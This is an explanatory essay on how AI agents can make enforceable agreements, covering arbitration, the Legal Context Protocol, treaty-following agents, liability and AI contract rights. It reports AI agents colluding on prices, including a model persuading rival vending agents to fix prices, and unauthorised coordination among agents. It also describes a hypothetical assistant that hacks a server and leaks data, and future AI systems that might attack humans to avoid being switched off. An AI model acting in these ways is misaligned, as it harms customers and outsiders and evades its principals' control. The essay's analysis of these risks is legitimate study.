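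The studio can easily suspend its agent by revoking the agent's key. But until the forecaster learns of the suspension, it may reasonably believe the agent can still make promises, and a court might hold the studio to them. The studio therefore has to notify every counterparty, and the notice should also cover jobs already running.

Arbitration, in which a private judge decides a dispute, is the oldest of these controls, and courts in most countries enforce foreign awards more readily than foreign judgments. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the system drafts decisions in two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft. Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* proposes a machine-readable procedure for disputes between agents,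 meant to produce decisions in days instead of months. It was an individual's draft, set to expire on 17 April 2026, and nobody seems to have adopted it.

| Control | In use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandates | Spending limits on payment networks | Mandates for lasting promises that involve no payment |
| Human approval | Approval of single deals, at each firm's choice | Common thresholds for agreements between agents |
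| Registration | Company registers, which cover principals | Public registers and shared IDs for agents |
| Expiry dates | Keys and certificates that lapse | Agent credentials that list role, supervisor and expiry date |
| Audit logs | Logs that each provider keeps for itself | Shared logs that both agents sign |
| Suspension | Blocking by the operator or a platform | A common notice that reaches every counterparty |
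| Arbitration | Human arbitrators, and AI drafts in some construction cases | Automated procedures for disputes between agents |

The controls in use protect principals and platforms from their own agents. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* finds that companies with shopping agents manage their risks through contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs. Controls still at the proposal stage mostly require two firms to trust the same record or institution. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are also drafting standard clauses for contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved their draft of May 2026.

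### The Legal Context Protocol

The most developed part of this infrastructure is a shared record of the terms. On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association announced the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard it maintains with the company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, agents can already pay and prove who they are, but they lack a reliable record of the terms.

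At minimum, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires a service to put one small file at a fixed place on its website. The file's only compulsory entry is the address of a document with the legal terms. That document must be a separate file that an agent can download, such as a PDF, not part of a web page. Everything else is optional and comes in four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
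|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any agent can find the terms | Which version applied, and whether using the service counts as acceptance |
| 2 | A hash of the terms, tied to the transaction | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | The buyer's signature over that hash, with a time | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | A chosen law, a way to settle disputes, and contacts | Whether a court will enforce those choices |

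Suppose that, at the second level, the forecaster's agent rents machines from a cloud provider. The agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the hash quoted for the deal. If the two match, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the hash. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the provider later produces a version with a higher cancellation fee, the forecaster can show that that version's hash differs from the one in the payment record.

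The association writes that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It proves which terms applied, so that a court or arbitrator can decide the rest. The record would not help if the forecaster's agent had misread the terms. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* lists optional additions such as escrow and a trusted program that compares what a seller promised with what it delivered. The program is meant for deals too small to be worth a dispute.

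The protocol suits a shop better than it suits the two clusters, because it assumes that one side publishes terms and the other pays. The forecaster and the studio instead negotiate and then swap favours. A March 2026 draft of the Legal Context Protocol did include a tier in which agents negotiate and both sign the result, for example in joint ventures. The firms could use such a record for their framework agreement, but they would have to sign a new version after every change, and it wouldn't include the agents' unwritten customs.

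It is also too early to judge the protocol by its results. The announcement names contributors but no customers, and it doesn't say how many transactions have taken place. Other drafts on the project's site date from before the launch, so details may have changed.

### Agents that must obey a text

Proof of the terms doesn't help if the studio's manager orders the agent to break them. *Treaty-Following AI*, which is about agreements between states, proposes agents that would refuse such orders. A treaty-following agent carries out its principal's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. If two states agreed never to use AI agents against each other's power grids, each would deploy agents built to refuse any order to act against the other's grids, whoever gave it.

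Under the proposal, AI agents would themselves carry out part of what states promise each other. Ordinary treaties on AI would require intrusive inspections, because each state would want to see what the other tells its agents to do. If the agents verifiably refuse forbidden orders, inspectors need to examine only the agents, not the orders. The proposal relies on current models' ability to reason about legal texts and on training techniques that already make models follow a written set of principles.

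A treaty also needs interpreting. The agents could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention, or the states could write special rules and set up a body to settle doubtful cases. The paper argues that an agent's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it, and that making agents legal persons would be unnecessary and potentially counterproductive.

The paper sets aside agents that private companies deploy, but its idea applies to them too. The forecaster and the studio could each install an agent that gives their lending agreement priority over the firm's later instructions. If a studio manager told the agent to keep the machines during a storm, it would refuse. If the firms also required every successor model to follow the agreement, the agreement would still hold after an upgrade.

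Attestation can provide only part of the evidence that the other firm runs such an agent, and the firm's staff could still bypass the agent by hand. The arrangement therefore stops a manager who gives a casual order more reliably than one determined to cheat.

An agent that never breaks the terms can also be too rigid. Suppose another customer offers the studio 30 units for its machines during a hurricane, while a delay would cost the forecaster only 10. If the studio sold the machines and paid the forecaster 15, both would be better off than if it kept its promise. A company run by people would probably do this. A treaty-following agent would refuse unless the terms allowed a buy-out, so the firms should include one and set its price in advance.

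The proposal understates how hard interpretation is for two firms. If their agents run on different models, the agents may interpret "storm" differently, and each would then refuse in good faith to do what the other considers its duty. States can set up a tribunal to settle such questions, but two firms would probably have to name an arbitrator.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

So far, keeping the agreement has been good for everyone in the story. Now suppose the forecaster and the studio also rent spare machines to outside customers, and their agents agree not to undercut each other. The payoff table for lending could describe this deal without changes, with undercutting as defection, but it leaves out the customers, who would pay more.

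The mechanisms that make an honest promise credible also help sustain a cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices up. Repeated dealing makes undercutting unprofitable, inspection reveals it, and losing a deposit penalises it. Requiring agents to act within a mandate from their principals does not prevent such collusion if the principals profit from it.

Pricing programs can reach such an arrangement without communicating. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program used only past prices and adjusted its own price to raise its profit. Two competing programs usually earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too,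 and both prices rose again over the next several rounds. The programs had learned to punish a price cut for a limited time, much like the two-month suspension in the draft lending agreement.

Sceptics pointed out that these programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market far simpler than a real one. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer answered the first point in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4, reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds without being told to collude. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Prices rose further when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

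Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer who used it from changes in pricing patterns, so the finding is less firm than a laboratory result.

Agents that can talk to each other may be able to coordinate without any learning. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded agents running rival vending machines to agree on prices. The model had been told to do whatever it took to make money, which makes the result less surprising, but many real companies give their staff similar goals.

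#### How competition law treats collusion

US and EU competition law forbid competitors to agree on prices, but a company may watch its rivals and match their prices on its own. In 2015 a poster seller on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States because he and his competitors had agreed on prices and then programmed their software to keep to them. The programs in Calvano's experiment made no agreement, so their owners might have broken no law, although customers would have paid the same high prices.

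Messages between the forecaster's and the studio's agents would look much more like an agreement. The firms could reply that nobody at either firm knew about the messages. Under the Model Law, a party generally can't escape a legal duty just because it used an automated system. The EU's highest court took a related approach in 2016 to travel agencies that had received a message about a cap on discounts through a shared booking system. Agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have gone along with the cap unless they had distanced themselves from it. By that logic, a manager who reads about a price deal in the agent's log should object at once.

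The law is less clear when competitors use the same software. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled that competing hotels didn't break the law merely by each licensing the same pricing software. California then amended its competition law, which from January 2026 expressly covers shared pricing software that draws on competitors' data, if companies use it as part of a conspiracy. Neither the ruling nor the amendment settles how the law treats separate agents that arrive at high prices by themselves. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) lists such collusion among the risks companies should expect.

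Price-fixing at least serves the agents' principals. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on large-scale, unauthorised coordination among agents. Outsiders need protection from this too, and principals can't protect them from coordination they don't know about.

### Who should do the supervising

One approach is to hold principals liable and let them supervise their own agents. This needs little new law, and the principal is well placed to choose the agent's instructions and limits. It works best when the harm falls on the counterparty, since the Model Law attributes even an agent's unexpected acts to the principal using it.

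People outside the agreement are harder to protect. In a discussion paper described by The Business Times, a Singapore working group imagines a personal assistant that has to book a class at midnight. The server with its user's data is down, so the assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's information. Nobody told it to, and a court might not find that anyone was careless. Liability also does little to deter a principal with few assets. If a company owns $10,000 and its agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10,000. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100, and it wouldn't pay $500 for a precaution that removed the danger.

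Supporters can answer that the law could require anyone who runs an agent to carry insurance, as it already does for drivers. This seems right for commercial agents, though insurers would need data on how often agents cause harm, and very little exists yet. The forecaster and the studio own data centres, so liability should already make them careful.

Standards bodies and platforms can act sooner than courts. A payment network can refuse a transaction in a fraction of a second, while a lawsuit comes months after the damage. But a platform might shut out an agent because it competes with the platform's own products rather than because it is dangerous. Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent while testing its own agent that buys from other shops for customers.

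Open standards reduce that danger. No company owns the Legal Context Protocol, and its founders have designed its governance to pass to a neutral foundation, though that hasn't happened yet. A harder problem is that platforms can monitor only what passes through them. The two clusters exchange machine time directly, so their agreement might never go through a payment network or a marketplace.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving some future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They consider very capable systems whose goals differ from ours. Humans could switch such a system off and it could attack them, so each side has a reason to strike first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that with these rights, as in the argument about repeated dealing, each side could expect to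 gain from many small trades and would lose those gains by attacking. Courts would make the individual trades safe.

The obvious danger with commercial agents is that principals would use them to avoid liability. The studio could have its agent sign everything in the agent's own name, and if the machines failed to arrive, the forecaster could sue only a program with an empty account. The law could require each agent to hold a minimum amount of money before signing anything, as it does with some companies. But the studio could still delete the agent or take its money, so the agent would need legal protection against its own operator, and would then no longer be a tool the studio uses to lend machines.

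Salib and Goldstein are writing about AI systems that might have reason to fight humans without contract rights. The two clusters don't pose that problem, and giving their agents contract rights would mainly replace a debtor that owns a data centre with one that owns nothing. The case for contract rights would be stronger if agents came to have lasting goals of their own, because a principal's liability can't reassure an agent that expects its principal to switch it off.
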